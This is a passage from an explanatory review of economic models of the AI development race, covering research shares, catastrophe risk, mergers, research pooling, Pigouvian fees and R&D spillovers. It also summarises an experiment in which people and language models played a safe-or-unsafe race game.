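Now suppose a common rule sets the same research share for all of them and aims for the highest joint payoff. Everyone's arrival moves together, so nobody's odds of winning change. The rule takes account of the whole hazard V, and the only gain from speed is r. The coordinated hurdle is therefore just

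V = r.

Gan assumes three developers, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. The racing hurdle then consists of these parts:

| Part | Formula | Size per month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | r | 0.25% |
| Hazard externality | (N − 1)r | 0.50% |
| Contest incentive | κ(N − 1)π | 7.50% |
| Racing hurdle | Nr + κ(N − 1)π | 8.25% |

Part of the catastrophe risk from a developer's speed falls on others, so the developer ignores it. This part is called the hazard externality. Crowding has a similar effect in the Armstrong race.

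The racing hurdle, rounded up to 8.3%, is 33 times the coordinated one. Racing developers put 50% of their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they use 0.06%, take 69 months and run a 6% risk. Research continues even at 0.06% because computing power grows almost 3,000-fold in 69 months. By the end, that share is more than three times as much computing power as the racing developers used for research at the start.

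A rule that delayed arrival by no more than 12 months would reduce the risk much less. The best such rule has a research share of 7.7% and a takeoff period of 30 months, and the risk is still 47%. These rules have to bind every developer, because a developer that slows down alone achieves only a fraction of the benefit.

### How much of the gap comes from the contest?

The contest incentive makes up 94% of the difference between the two hurdles. Its share of the difference in risk, which is what people care about, is harder to state. Gan measured it by removing the contest and the hazard externality one at a time.

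| | Hurdle per month | Research share | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing without the hazard externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Racing without the contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the 69-percentage-point gap between racing and the common rule. If the hazard externality is removed first, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap.

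The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A racing developer counts only a third of the hazard it creates, so any private gain from speed counts three times as much relative to that hazard. Once the developer has to count all of its own hazard, the contest adds 2.5% to the hurdle instead of 7.5%. An alliance that removed either force alone would therefore close more than half the gap. Gan finds that developers who published every discovery immediately would lose both reasons to race.

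The result also depends on how dangerous the takeoff is. Gan repeated the calculation with a 25% risk of catastrophe at full speed. The common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8%, and the contest explains less of the gap:

| Risk at full speed | Contest removed first | Contest removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

This happens because of how Gan sets the strength of the contest, κ. He assumes that racing developers use 50% of their computers for research, then picks the κ that would make them do so after counting every other incentive. When the danger is lower, a month of delay at that speed saves only 1.7% instead of 8.3%. Discounting and the hazard externality still account for 0.75%, so the contest needs to account for only about 1%.

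### More developers

If the prize, the value of each business and κ are held fixed, the hurdle rises with the number of developers, because each developer bears a smaller part of the hazard it creates and has more rivals to take the prize from.

| Developers | Hurdle per month | Research share | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
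| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Five developers give the same outcome as four, because safety research takes 5% of the computers, which leaves at most 95% for capability research.

In these calculations, a newcomer brings its own computers but doesn't add to the industry's total hazard at a given speed. Gan also tried the more natural assumption that every extra developer adds a fixed amount of danger. The formula then gives hurdles of 7.5%, 8.3% and 8.0% for two, three and four developers, so the fourth makes each of the others slightly more patient. Total risk still rose with each developer Gan added, up to five, because each brought another project that could go wrong. As in the patent races, an extra rival's effect on each firm's effort depends on a detail of how the costs work.

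### What Gan's numbers rest on

Gan's inputs are assumptions about a scenario, not estimates from data on real developers. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 25% is another group's forecast of the chance that a misaligned AI takes over by 2100. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%, but unlike the model, they don't assume a takeoff at full speed. If the risk at full speed were below about 11.8%, discounting and the hazard externality alone would push developers past a 50% research share, and the contest would not be needed to explain a share that high.

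The outcomes are sensitive to κ, which nobody has measured. At half the baseline value, three developers race at a research share of 8% and the risk is 49%. At twice the baseline, they race at the 95% limit and the risk is 81%. If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ leads developers to choose a research share of 50%, and with κ kept at 0.075 they race at the limit.

Gan's discount rate of 0.25% a month, or about 3% a year, is low for a company in a risky business. At 1% a month, the same racing hurdle of 8.25% would consist of 1% for discounting, 2% for the hazard externality and 5.25% for the contest. The contest would still be the largest part, but the common rule would allow a faster pace because its hurdle would be four times as high.

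The common rule is best only for the developers. It leaves out what customers gain from better AI and what everyone else loses in a catastrophe, so the best pace for society could be faster or slower.

Under most of these changes, separate developers still go faster than a common rule would let them. The size of the difference, and how much of it the contest causes, are much less certain.

### Races with people and language models

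In Gan's model, developers choose one research share at the start and can't react if a rival pulls ahead. Real competitors can react, and in the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, people responded to what their opponent had just done. The experiment also makes it possible to compare real choices with an equilibrium.

In each round, Unsafe paid more than Safe: 2.4 points instead of 1 against a Safe opponent, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The winner got another 100 points, worth £2. Only a winner could have a setback, which wiped out all its earnings. The probability of a setback was the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe. Players therefore competed for the prize, but one player's Unsafe choices did not add to the other's risk of a setback.

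Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 at a maximum risk of 10%, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. The researchers looked for equilibria among four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that start with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy the opponent's last move. At 10% and 60%, the equilibrium strategies start with Unsafe, and two players who use them stay Unsafe to the end. At 90%, the only equilibrium is to start with Safe and then copy.

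Always playing Safe was never an equilibrium. An opponent could play Unsafe once, then copy the other developer's Safe moves and win by half a step. At a maximum risk of 60%, that single Unsafe move had at most a 12% chance of causing a setback.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. They compared seven models with 340 of the human participants and with an evolutionary model based on the four strategies. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices for the five models with a published breakdown by risk. The human figures exclude the first round.

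| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

People were somewhat more cautious at the two higher risks than at 10%, but Unsafe play at 90% fell far less than the predicted collapse. At 10% and 60%, people played more safely than predicted. Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model came close to the data only when they added a lot of noise, so that players often switched strategy at random and were only slightly more likely to copy a strategy that had a higher payoff.

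We can't tell from the experiment how much of the Unsafe play was due to the contest, because every participant had a rival and the same prize to win, and nobody played a version in which speed didn't affect who won. The stakes were also only a few pounds, and the researchers added the 10% condition after seeing the first results.

The language models differed more from one another than from people as a group. The Gemini models became safer as the risk rose, but much more gradually than the theory predicts. The two GPT models barely reacted. Claude Opus 5 came closest to the prediction at the extremes, almost always playing Unsafe at 10% risk and Safe at 90%. But over the first five rounds it played Unsafe only 33% of the time across all three conditions, which implies that it also played mostly Safe at 60%, where the equilibrium is Unsafe. Claude Sonnet 5 played Unsafe 22% of the time.

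A language model may match the prediction without having worked out the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs only 17% of the time. They didn't report the same test for the seven models they compared with people, so it is hard to know whether those models were weighing the risk or reacting to the wording.

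The researchers told some models how their company's executive felt about risk, using one of six descriptions that ranged from cautious to bold. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using the two GPT models. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither became steadily less safe as the number of players grew, but the payoffs in each round also changed with that number, so the races don't isolate the effect of an extra competitor.

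## Is the race safer when developers merge or pool their research?

In the models so far, removing a developer from the race also removed its computers. In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe is 75% with three developers and 53% with two, but each developer has the same computing power in both cases. In a real merger, both companies' computers, staff and money stay in the race under one owner.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

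In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) hold the industry's total resources fixed and vary the number of firms that divide them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm splits its resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival.

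They find that when more firms divide the same pool, more of it goes into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. A merger therefore makes the race slower and safer.

Firms can also expect to gain from AGI only if there are fewer of them than a critical number. With more firms, they can expect to lose, but they race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate". Suppose a safe win is worth 10, a catastrophe is worth −20 to every firm, and the risk is 40% whoever wins. Winning is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, but letting a rival win is worth −8. Each firm would prefer that nobody reach AGI, but would rather win than let a rival win.

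More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They also make it safer when there are few firms, but more dangerous when the number of firms is above the critical number. A simplified example, which is not the paper's model, shows how this can happen. In it, the risk of catastrophe equals the share of resources that the winner put into speed. A safe win is worth 10, a catastrophe is worth −10 to every firm, and firms discount the future at 5% a year. A firm that put everything into speed would finish at a rate of 5% a year, or 50% a year if it had ten times the resources.

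| Firms | Risk with few resources per firm | Risk with ten times as many | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.9% | 21.4% | Positive |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% | Zero |
| 4 | 25.9% | 27.0% | Negative |

Extra resources here lead firms to put a slightly larger share into safety when there are two of them, but a slightly larger share into speed when there are four. In both cases, the extra resources bring the end of the race closer. Two firms expect to gain from the race, so they lose less by waiting, whereas four firms expect to lose, so holding back delays their loss by less.

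In an industry with few developers, a policy that limits access to chips could leave each developer with too few for safety. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two rivals with a single developer. In their model, development itself creates the danger, and each firm decides when to stop permanently. If the two firms can see each other's decisions immediately, the more advanced one never stops earlier than a firm with no active competitor would. So replacing two rivals with one developer cannot make the technology advance further, but it may not reduce how far it advances. If a rival's progress cuts a firm's profits by the same percentage however advanced the firm is, the rivals stop exactly where a lone firm would.

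### Two rivals can be worse than three

Polborn, one of the three economists behind the fixed-pool model, had earlier reached a different conclusion in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In that model, each developer decides how tightly to restrict its AI. Looser restrictions make the AI stronger and more likely to win, but if any developer's AI crosses an unknown danger threshold, everyone suffers the catastrophe.

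The risk depends only on the least restricted AI. A developer with tighter restrictions than a rival can loosen them to the rival's level and improve its chance of winning without adding any danger, so all developers end up at the same level. The developer that values winning most has the strongest reason to loosen restrictions further, so its preferences alone determine which levels can last.

Let a catastrophe be worth −1 to a developer, losing safely 0, and winning v to the developer that values it most. The parameter α measures how much a stronger AI improves the chance of winning. If danger rises in proportion to looseness, the risk with N developers is

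1 / [1 + N²(1 + v/N) / ((N − 1)αv)].

With v = 0.1, the formula gives these risks:

| Developers | Strength matters moderately (α = 3) | Strength matters greatly (α = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| 4 | 5.2% | 35.4% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32.0% |

A lone developer takes no risk because it has no competitors. But a merger that reduces three developers to two raises the risk slightly if v, the value of winning relative to the harm of a catastrophe, is at most 1. With more developers, loosening restrictions a little is less likely to decide who wins, while a catastrophe is just as bad for the developer that causes it, so each developer has less reason to loosen them. If v is above 1, three developers are riskier than two.

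The table shows the safest equilibrium in each case. Each case also has an equilibrium in which every developer drops all restrictions, because a developer that keeps restrictions when the others have none falls behind without making anyone safer.

The attitudes of the merging developers can matter much more than their number. Suppose α = 3 and there are three developers, two cautious ones that value winning at 0.1 and a reckless one that values it at 0.5. Polborn's formula gives a risk of 22.2%. If a cautious developer takes over the reckless one and keeps control, the risk falls to 6.7%. If the two cautious developers merge instead, it rises to 23.1%.

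The two papers disagree partly because they treat safety differently. In the fixed-pool model, safety uses resources that could have gone into speed, and having more firms shifts resources away from safety. In Polborn's model, restrictions have no direct cost. The increase in risk when three developers become two is also small, so his result is better evidence that not every merger improves safety than that mergers are generally harmful.

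### Which developers merge

In the Armstrong race, the effect of a merger on safety can depend heavily on which developers merge. When everyone knows all capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team, divided by enmity. The table applies this formula to three developers with capabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and an enmity of 1. The calculation is new, not a result from the original paper, and the capabilities after each merger are assumptions.

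| Arrangement | Capabilities | Lead | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.3 | 70% |
| The top two merge | 1.1, 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| The bottom two merge | 0.9, 0.85 | 0.05 | 95% |

Both mergers leave two developers, but merging the top two cuts the risk by 30 percentage points, while merging the bottom two adds 25. Merging the top two removes the leader's closest follower. This helps even if the merged developer is no stronger than the old leader, because its lead is then 0.4 and the risk is 60%. Merging the bottom two creates a close follower. That merger would reduce the risk only if the merged developer overtook the old leader and led by more than 0.3, which would require a capability above 1.2.

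The same reasoning applies when a developer joins a richer company that has no competing AI, as xAI did. The extra resources make this race safer if they lengthen the leader's lead and more dangerous if they help a follower catch up.

Research on patent races gives a similar reason to care about the gap. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader tries harder than the follower and that both try harder as the gap narrows. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), they found that the winner often behaves as if it had no rival, and that competition could affect its behaviour only in the first stage of that race.

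In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a follower drops out if the leader can be sure of staying ahead. Even a follower that is almost as likely to win as the leader keeps going only if it has some hope of becoming the favourite. A merger between leading developers could therefore end the race by leaving rivals no chance of catching up, and the merged developer could then slow down.

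But AI developers, unlike the firms in these patent races, can cut safety to catch up. A follower that might have given up a patent race could gamble instead, as players who were behind in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment may have done. The Armstrong formula covers such gambles, but only when everyone can see the gap. A follower that doesn't know how far behind it is may keep taking risks after a merger has made them pointless.

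### What a merger gives up

These models treat a developer's safety as a matter of degree. In practice, developers may try different methods without knowing which will work. Suppose three developers each have a method with a 60% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one works is 94%. If the developers merge and choose a single method, the chance falls to 60%.

This variety helps if developers share a working method before anyone builds a dangerous system, because one success is then enough. But if every developer releases a system using its own method and any failure is catastrophic, all three methods must work, and the chance of that is only 22%. A merged developer could also run several safety teams, but managers who favour one approach may stop funding the others.

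A merger can also create a single point of failure. A theft of the model, a bad decision by the chief executive or a flaw in a shared testing method could affect the whole project. Without the merger, a rival might have noticed the problem or had a safer system ready. In the example above, the merged leader still has a 40% risk of disaster, and no other developer's precautions can lower it.

The owner of the merged company would also have more power over everyone else. These models include only developers' payoffs, so they leave out customers who might pay higher prices and citizens who might have no say over a very powerful system. Polborn concludes that having a variety of developers is "not necessarily harmful from a safety perspective". If going from three developers to two adds little safety, these harms could easily outweigh it.

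Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider adding a developer instead. They find that a public project that puts safety ahead of speed improves the outcome in some circumstances, partly because its private competitors become more cautious. UChicago Harris reports that Switzerland is pursuing a similar idea. A public project would avoid putting the whole industry under one private owner, but it depends on rivals slowing down in response. In Polborn's model, rivals would not slow down, because the least restricted system determines the risk however careful the public project is.

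### Sharing every discovery with everyone

Developers could instead remain separate and share their research. Gan studies an idealized version of open source in which every developer publishes each capability finding immediately. They all work from the same frontier (the most advanced technology available) and finish the race together.

Pooling research removes the contest incentive, because nobody can get ahead. It also removes the hazard externality. If one of three developers does a little more research, the change in the shared arrival date and the rise in total hazard are both a third as large as if all three had done so. The developer therefore compares the full hazard per month saved with its discount rate, which is the same comparison as under a common rule, and the hurdle is V = r.

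Complete sharing therefore brings the developers to the coordinated pace, with an average research share of 0.06% and a 6% risk of catastrophe. The model determines only the average share, so one developer could do most of the research while the others do very little.

Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of this:

1. **Publication takes time.** A developer that publishes late keeps a head start, and part of the contest returns. With his formula, a developer that finishes six months before two level rivals wins 44% of the time instead of a third.
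2. **Developers keep some research private.** They then have a reason to speed up that work.
3. **Foreign rivals can read the findings too.** Gan leaves their response out of the model.

The result is also about capability findings. Publishing safety research may lower the danger, but it doesn't stop a developer from getting ahead.

### Pools that leave someone out

Suppose developers A and B share all their capability findings and C remains an outsider. If A and B never duplicate each other's work, each benefits from twice as much research. In Gan's formula for arrival dates, this cuts their takeoff period from 18 months to 14.4 without any change in their research shares. If C still takes 18 months, its chance of winning falls from a third to 28%, and it has to speed up to regain its original chance.

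Pooling gives A and B less reason to hurry, because neither can beat the other. But either can still take the prize from C through research. Gan doesn't analyse a pool of this kind. If we repeat his steps for two members and an outsider that all start level, the members face a hurdle of 2.25% a month, of which about 1.9 percentage points come from the contest with C. This is much lower than the 8.25% they face when all three compete separately, but still nine times the coordinated hurdle.

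The members can therefore go faster with the same computers, but they have less motive to. The worst case may be a partial pool, in which A and B share enough to speed each other up but keep enough secret to go on racing.

In the Armstrong race, developers who share research without merging can create much more danger than if they merged. Suppose the top two in the earlier example pool their research and rise from 0.9 and 0.6 to 1.0 and 0.9. The lead falls from 0.3 to 0.1, which raises the risk from 70% to 90%, whereas a merger would lower it to 40%. To bring the risk back to 70%, pooling would also have to reduce the enmity between them from 1 to one third.

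### Sharing partway through a race

*Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) studies two firms that must each make two discoveries, one after the other. The leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder if the follower catches up. The paper also examines licensing, in which the leader gives the follower access to its results, and joint ventures, in which the firms coordinate their early research. A licence granted after the leader's first discovery brings the firms level, so it can start the most intense part of the race.

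The patent-race example in the previous section had a prize of 100, and the firms paid for research each year until someone won. Adding an earlier discovery gives these equilibrium spending levels:

| Position | Spending per year |
|---|---|
| Leader, with one discovery left | 3.6 |
| Follower, with two discoveries left | 1.6 |
| Each firm, if both have one left | 11.1 |

Once one firm has taken the lead, the final discovery takes another 3.8 years on average, or 1.5 years if the leader licenses its result immediately. Licensing also reduces the firms' combined expected payoff from 70 to 67 in this example, so no licence fee would make both better off. Discounting or costly duplication could change that.

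A joint venture for the early stage gives firms less reason to rush while they work together, but they enter the final stage tied and then race. For AI, the final stage could be the wrong one to leave to competition. Gan assumes that three quarters of the hazard at full speed comes in the second half of the capability scale, which takes only the last three of the 18 months.

Firms may also be least willing to share at that point. In *Optimal Technology Sharing Strategies in Dynamic Games of R&D*, firms generally become less likely to share as they get closer to bringing a product to market. Sharing avoids duplicated work and speeds up research, but it strengthens a competitor. The pattern can reverse if profits will be low when both firms sell the product, or if one firm is better at research than the other. An AI pool that depends on voluntary sharing might therefore break down near the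 end of the race unless its members had already committed to sharing.

### Charging developers for the speed-up

A recent proposal would let developers make deals with one another but charge them for the extra danger. It builds on *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), which studied two developers deciding when to release a powerful AI. In Tan's model, a catastrophe harms both developers equally, whichever of them causes it, so the harm cancels out when a developer compares releasing first with releasing second.

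Suppose releasing the AI costs 10, it is safe with a probability of 80%, and each developer loses 100 in a catastrophe. The AI's value is 30, of which the follower gets 10%. Going first then yields 0.9 × 0.8 × 30 − 20 − 10 = −8.4, while going second yields −17.6. Both would be better off if nobody released it, but each would rather go first than second.

Tan calls the range of values where this happens the suicide region. In this example, it runs from 15.6 to 41.7. Doubling the damage from a catastrophe extends the region to 69.4 instead of deterring release. Sharing the prize can eliminate the region, which here requires giving the follower 40%. Tan's other remedy is to make developers legally liable for the damage.

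*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) adds deals between developers to this model. Two developers that share data, computers or technical discoveries become more valuable and reach release sooner, which leaves less time for safety research. Kapelko proposes a matchmaker that arranges these deals and checks that both sides keep to them. It would charge a Pigouvian fee, one equal to the extra damage a deal is expected to cause others, and spend the money on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended.

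Developers would take part only if the deal was worth more to them than the fee. Kapelko expects large companies to meet this condition. But in his formulas, the fee and the gain both rise in proportion to the improvement from the deal, so a more productive deal is no easier to afford. Whether the gain covers the fee depends on the developers' value relative to the damage. For example, if the damage is 100, release is five years away, and the safety learning rate and the growth rate of the developers' value are both 20% a year, the two developers must be worth at least 36.8 on average to cover the fee. If the damage is very large compared with their value, the matchmaker arranges no deals and raises no money.

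Developers might also avoid the fee by dealing directly. Kapelko assumes that direct deals are expensive to find, negotiate and enforce, and that the matchmaker can exclude developers from future deals if they bypass it. Anthropic's computing deals with SpaceX are evidence against the first assumption, at least for computers. Exclusion is also a weak threat if developers can find good partners without help. Kapelko notes that patent pools, in which companies license their patents together, can fail when members want to block outsiders. He relies on public records and exclusion to prevent the same failure in his scheme.

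Even if developers pay, some alignment research also makes AI more capable. In Kapelko's simpler calculation, enough deals can make release safe before the leading developer is ready, but only if this leakage is below a critical level. When he accounts more carefully for how safety accumulates, any leakage at all means that beyond some number of deals, the money speeds up the race more than it improves safety.

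## What does sharing research do to spending on capability and on safety?

A research pool changes how much its members spend as well as what they know. A developer that gets a rival's findings for free may do less research of its own, or its own research may become more useful because it has more to build on. Economists have studied this choice since the 1980s in ordinary industries, where research makes products cheaper without putting anyone in danger. In their models, the effect on spending depends on how easily findings leak from one firm to another. In AI, this could differ between safety and capability research.

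### Two firms that cut their costs

d’Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, modelled two firms that sell the same product. Each firm first chooses how much research to do, which lowers its production cost, and then how much to produce. If Q is their total output, the price is a − bQ, so the price drops when either firm produces more.

Some of the benefit of each firm's research leaks to the other. If firm 1's research lowers its own cost per unit by x₁, it also lowers firm 2's by βx₁ for free. The fraction β, called the spillover, is 0 if nothing leaks and 1 if the rival benefits as much as the firm that did the research. Firm 1's cost per unit is therefore A − x₁ − βx₂, where A is the cost before any research and x₂ is the amount firm 2's research lowers its own cost. Firm 1's research costs γx₁²/2, so each further cut is more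 expensive than the last.

Once both firms have done their research, competition leads firm 1 to sell

q₁ = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂]/(3b).

Firm 1's profit is bq₁² − γx₁²/2. The last term in the brackets, (2β − 1)x₂, is the effect of firm 2's research. Each unit of x₂ lowers firm 1's cost by β, but it also lowers firm 2's own cost, which makes firm 2 a stronger competitor. In this market, a firm's sales respond twice as strongly to its own cost as to its rival's, so firm 2's research helps firm 1 only if 2β is greater than 1.

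A firm that sets its research budget alone ignores what its research does to the other firm. In equilibrium, each firm chooses

x = (a − A)(2 − β)/[4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)].

If the firms set their research budgets together to maximise their total profit, but still compete when they sell, each does

x = (a − A)(1 + β)/[4.5bγ − (1 + β)²].

The second amount is larger only when 1 + β is greater than 2 − β, which means that β must exceed one half.

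For example, let a = 150, A = 50, b = 1 and γ = 4.

| Spillover | Research budgets | Cost cut from own research | Cost cut including the rival's research | Research spending per firm | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Separate | 11.4 | 13.6 | 258 | 75.8 |
| 0.2 | Joint | 7.2 | 8.7 | 105 | 72.5 |
| 0.8 | Separate | 7.6 | 13.6 | 115 | 75.8 |
| 0.8 | Joint | 12.2 | 22.0 | 297 | 81.3 |

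When little of the benefit of a firm's research leaks to its rival, the firm does research in large part to take the rival's sales. Firms that decide their research spending together lose this motive and cut spending by 59%. When most of the benefit leaks, a firm deciding alone holds back because its rival would gain so much without paying. Deciding together removes this problem, and spending rises to 2.6 times what the firms would spend if they decided separately.

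Joint budgets raise profits per firm from 1,177 to 1,208 at the low spillover and from 1,320 to 1,355 at the high one. The firms would therefore want to cooperate even at the low spillover, where customers get less of the product at a higher price.

### Joint budgets and shared results

In this model, cooperation changes who sets the budgets but not how much research leaks between firms. In 1992, Kamien, Muller and Zang treated budget-setting and sharing as separate choices, so firms can set their budgets together, share all their results, or do both.

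As Flamm and Wang summarise it in *SEMATECH Revisited*, a fraction β of each dollar that a rival spends on research counts as if the firm had spent it itself, and sharing all results raises β to 1. The next table applies this to the same two firms, assuming that a cost cut of x takes 2x² of research spending, including spending that leaks in from the rival. The numbers differ from those above because research spending, rather than finished cost cuts, leaks between the firms here.

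| Arrangement | Cost cut, β = 0.2 | Spending per firm, β = 0.2 | Cost cut, β = 0.8 | Spending per firm, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 11.1 | 206 | 7.1 | 57 |
| Joint budgets only | 7.1 | 85 | 11.1 | 137 |
| Shared results only | 5.9 | 35 | 5.9 | 35 |
| Joint budgets and shared results | 12.5 | 156 | 12.5 | 156 |

Firms make the least progress when they share results but set their research budgets separately, because each can use the research the other pays for and its own research no longer gives it an advantage. They make the most progress when they share results and set budgets together. *Competing Research Joint Ventures* (Kamien and Zang, 1993) restates the earlier finding that this combination also leads to lower prices and higher profits than doing only one or neither, provided every firm in the industry takes part.

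The table also shows why spending is a poor measure of research. When the spillover is 0.2, firms that move from no cooperation to full cooperation each spend 24% less, but their costs fall further because they no longer pay twice for the same work.

### Applying the rule to AI

AI safety findings plausibly spread easily while capability findings do not, since a developer gains something when its rivals' systems become safer but loses its lead if they learn how to build a stronger model. In a correction to their article, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) added that general, early-stage research usually leaks more than work on a specific product. The spillover rate β also depends on the contract between the firms, and a shared laboratory could bring it close to 1.

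If β is 0.8 for safety and 0.2 for capability, the first example implies that joint budgets would raise safety research by 61% and cut capability research by 36%. Developers could then shift effort from capability to safety just by setting their budgets together. But those formulas describe firms that sell a product in a market that grows when costs fall, and an AI race differs in ways that affect the predictions for both safety and capability.

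When two developers compete for a single prize of fixed size, a capability finding puts the developer that made it ahead by 1 − β, where β is the fraction that leaks. This lead raises that developer's chance of winning and lowers the other's by the same amount. A rival's capability research therefore hurts a developer at any spillover below 1, with no threshold at one half. Apart from the value of getting the prize sooner, the two developers would jointly want less capability research even if most of it leaked. This is why research falls so far under the common rule in Gan's model.

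That argument holds only if every competitor is in the alliance. If there is an outsider, joint budgets could increase capability research, because findings that spread among the members help them beat the outsider.

The threshold also disappears for safety research, because a catastrophe caused by one developer harms the other too. Suppose a finding makes its discoverer's system safer by one unit and the rival's system safer by β. Each developer then faces 1 + β units less danger. A developer that sets its budget alone considers only its own half of this benefit, whereas developers that set their budgets jointly consider all of it. Joint budgeting should therefore increase safety research even if no findings leak.

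So for two developers with no outsider, the prediction is more reliable than the theory behind it. The prediction is less reliable if we don't assume that safety and capability are separate kinds of research with fixed spillovers.

Many findings improve both capability and safety. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could prevent an accident, but it could also make the model a better product and a more useful research assistant. Alliance members can't raise one budget and cut the other if the same project belongs to both. They would also be tempted to describe capability work as safety research, particularly if the alliance paid for it. Kapelko's scheme for funding alignment research has the same weakness.

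Developers also have some control over what leaks. They may keep a safety finding secret if it reveals how their model works, or if customers will pay more for a system that makes fewer mistakes. But capability findings may leak more than developers would like, because researchers talk to each other and change jobs. Sakakibara's *Strategic Research Partnerships in Japan* cites lifetime employment as one reason Japanese companies have relied so much on research consortia, organisations that carry out research for several firms. Few researchers moved to competitors, so their employers needed another way to exchange knowledge.

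High leakage of capability findings would matter most if developers earned their money mainly from ordinary sales, because the original threshold would then apply and joint budgets could lead to more capability research. Developers today sell products but also hope to be first with something much more powerful, so neither the market model nor the fixed-prize model describes them fully.

### When better safety makes the race faster

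If the race continues, more safety research lowers the risk less than one might expect. Gan works out what would happen if every developer had to devote more than the usual 5% of its computing power to safety.

| Share for safety | Capability research share when racing | Risk when racing | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

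Raising safety's share of computing power from 5% to 25% reduces the risk by less than a third, partly because of diminishing returns. Gan assumes that half of what developers learn about safety at the usual 5% share needs no dedicated computers, and that the other half grows with the square root of the share. The fivefold increase therefore makes learning about safety only 62% faster.

The other reason is that developers speed up capability research. If they kept it at 50% of their computing power, the risk under Gan's formulas would be about 46% with the larger safety share. Instead they raise it to 75%, using all the computing power not spent on safety, and the risk is 53.6%. The extra capability research cancels about a quarter of the reduction in risk from the larger safety share.

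Something similar happens when safety research becomes more productive without using more computers, as it might if developers shared their findings:

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if capability research stays at 50% | Capability research share when racing | Risk when racing | Part of the gain given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% | None |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
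| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 44% | 29% |

The racing hurdle stays at 8.25% in these calculations, but more productive safety research changes the value of a month of delay in two ways. A developer learns more in that month, which raises the value, but less danger remains to be removed, which lowers it. At a research share of 50%, the second effect is slightly stronger, so waiting is worth a little less and developers speed up.

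Developers also race faster when safety research is less productive. At three quarters of the baseline productivity, they learn too little from an extra month to make waiting worthwhile. They race at the 95% limit, and the risk reaches 89%. The baseline happens to be close to the point where waiting is most valuable, so a change in either direction speeds up the race. With other starting values, better safety research might lead developers to wait longer.

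Even so, developers keep roughly two thirds to three quarters of the gain in the table. Pooling safety findings would be worthwhile in this model even if it did not change the pace, although a common rule on capability research would do far more.

Gan sets the safety share himself, so his calculations can't be used to determine whether joint budgeting would lead developers to spend more on safety. The developers in his model get no value from the computers that serve customers, so if they could choose the share, they would move all of those computers into safety research, which real companies would not do.

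### What SEMATECH's members spent

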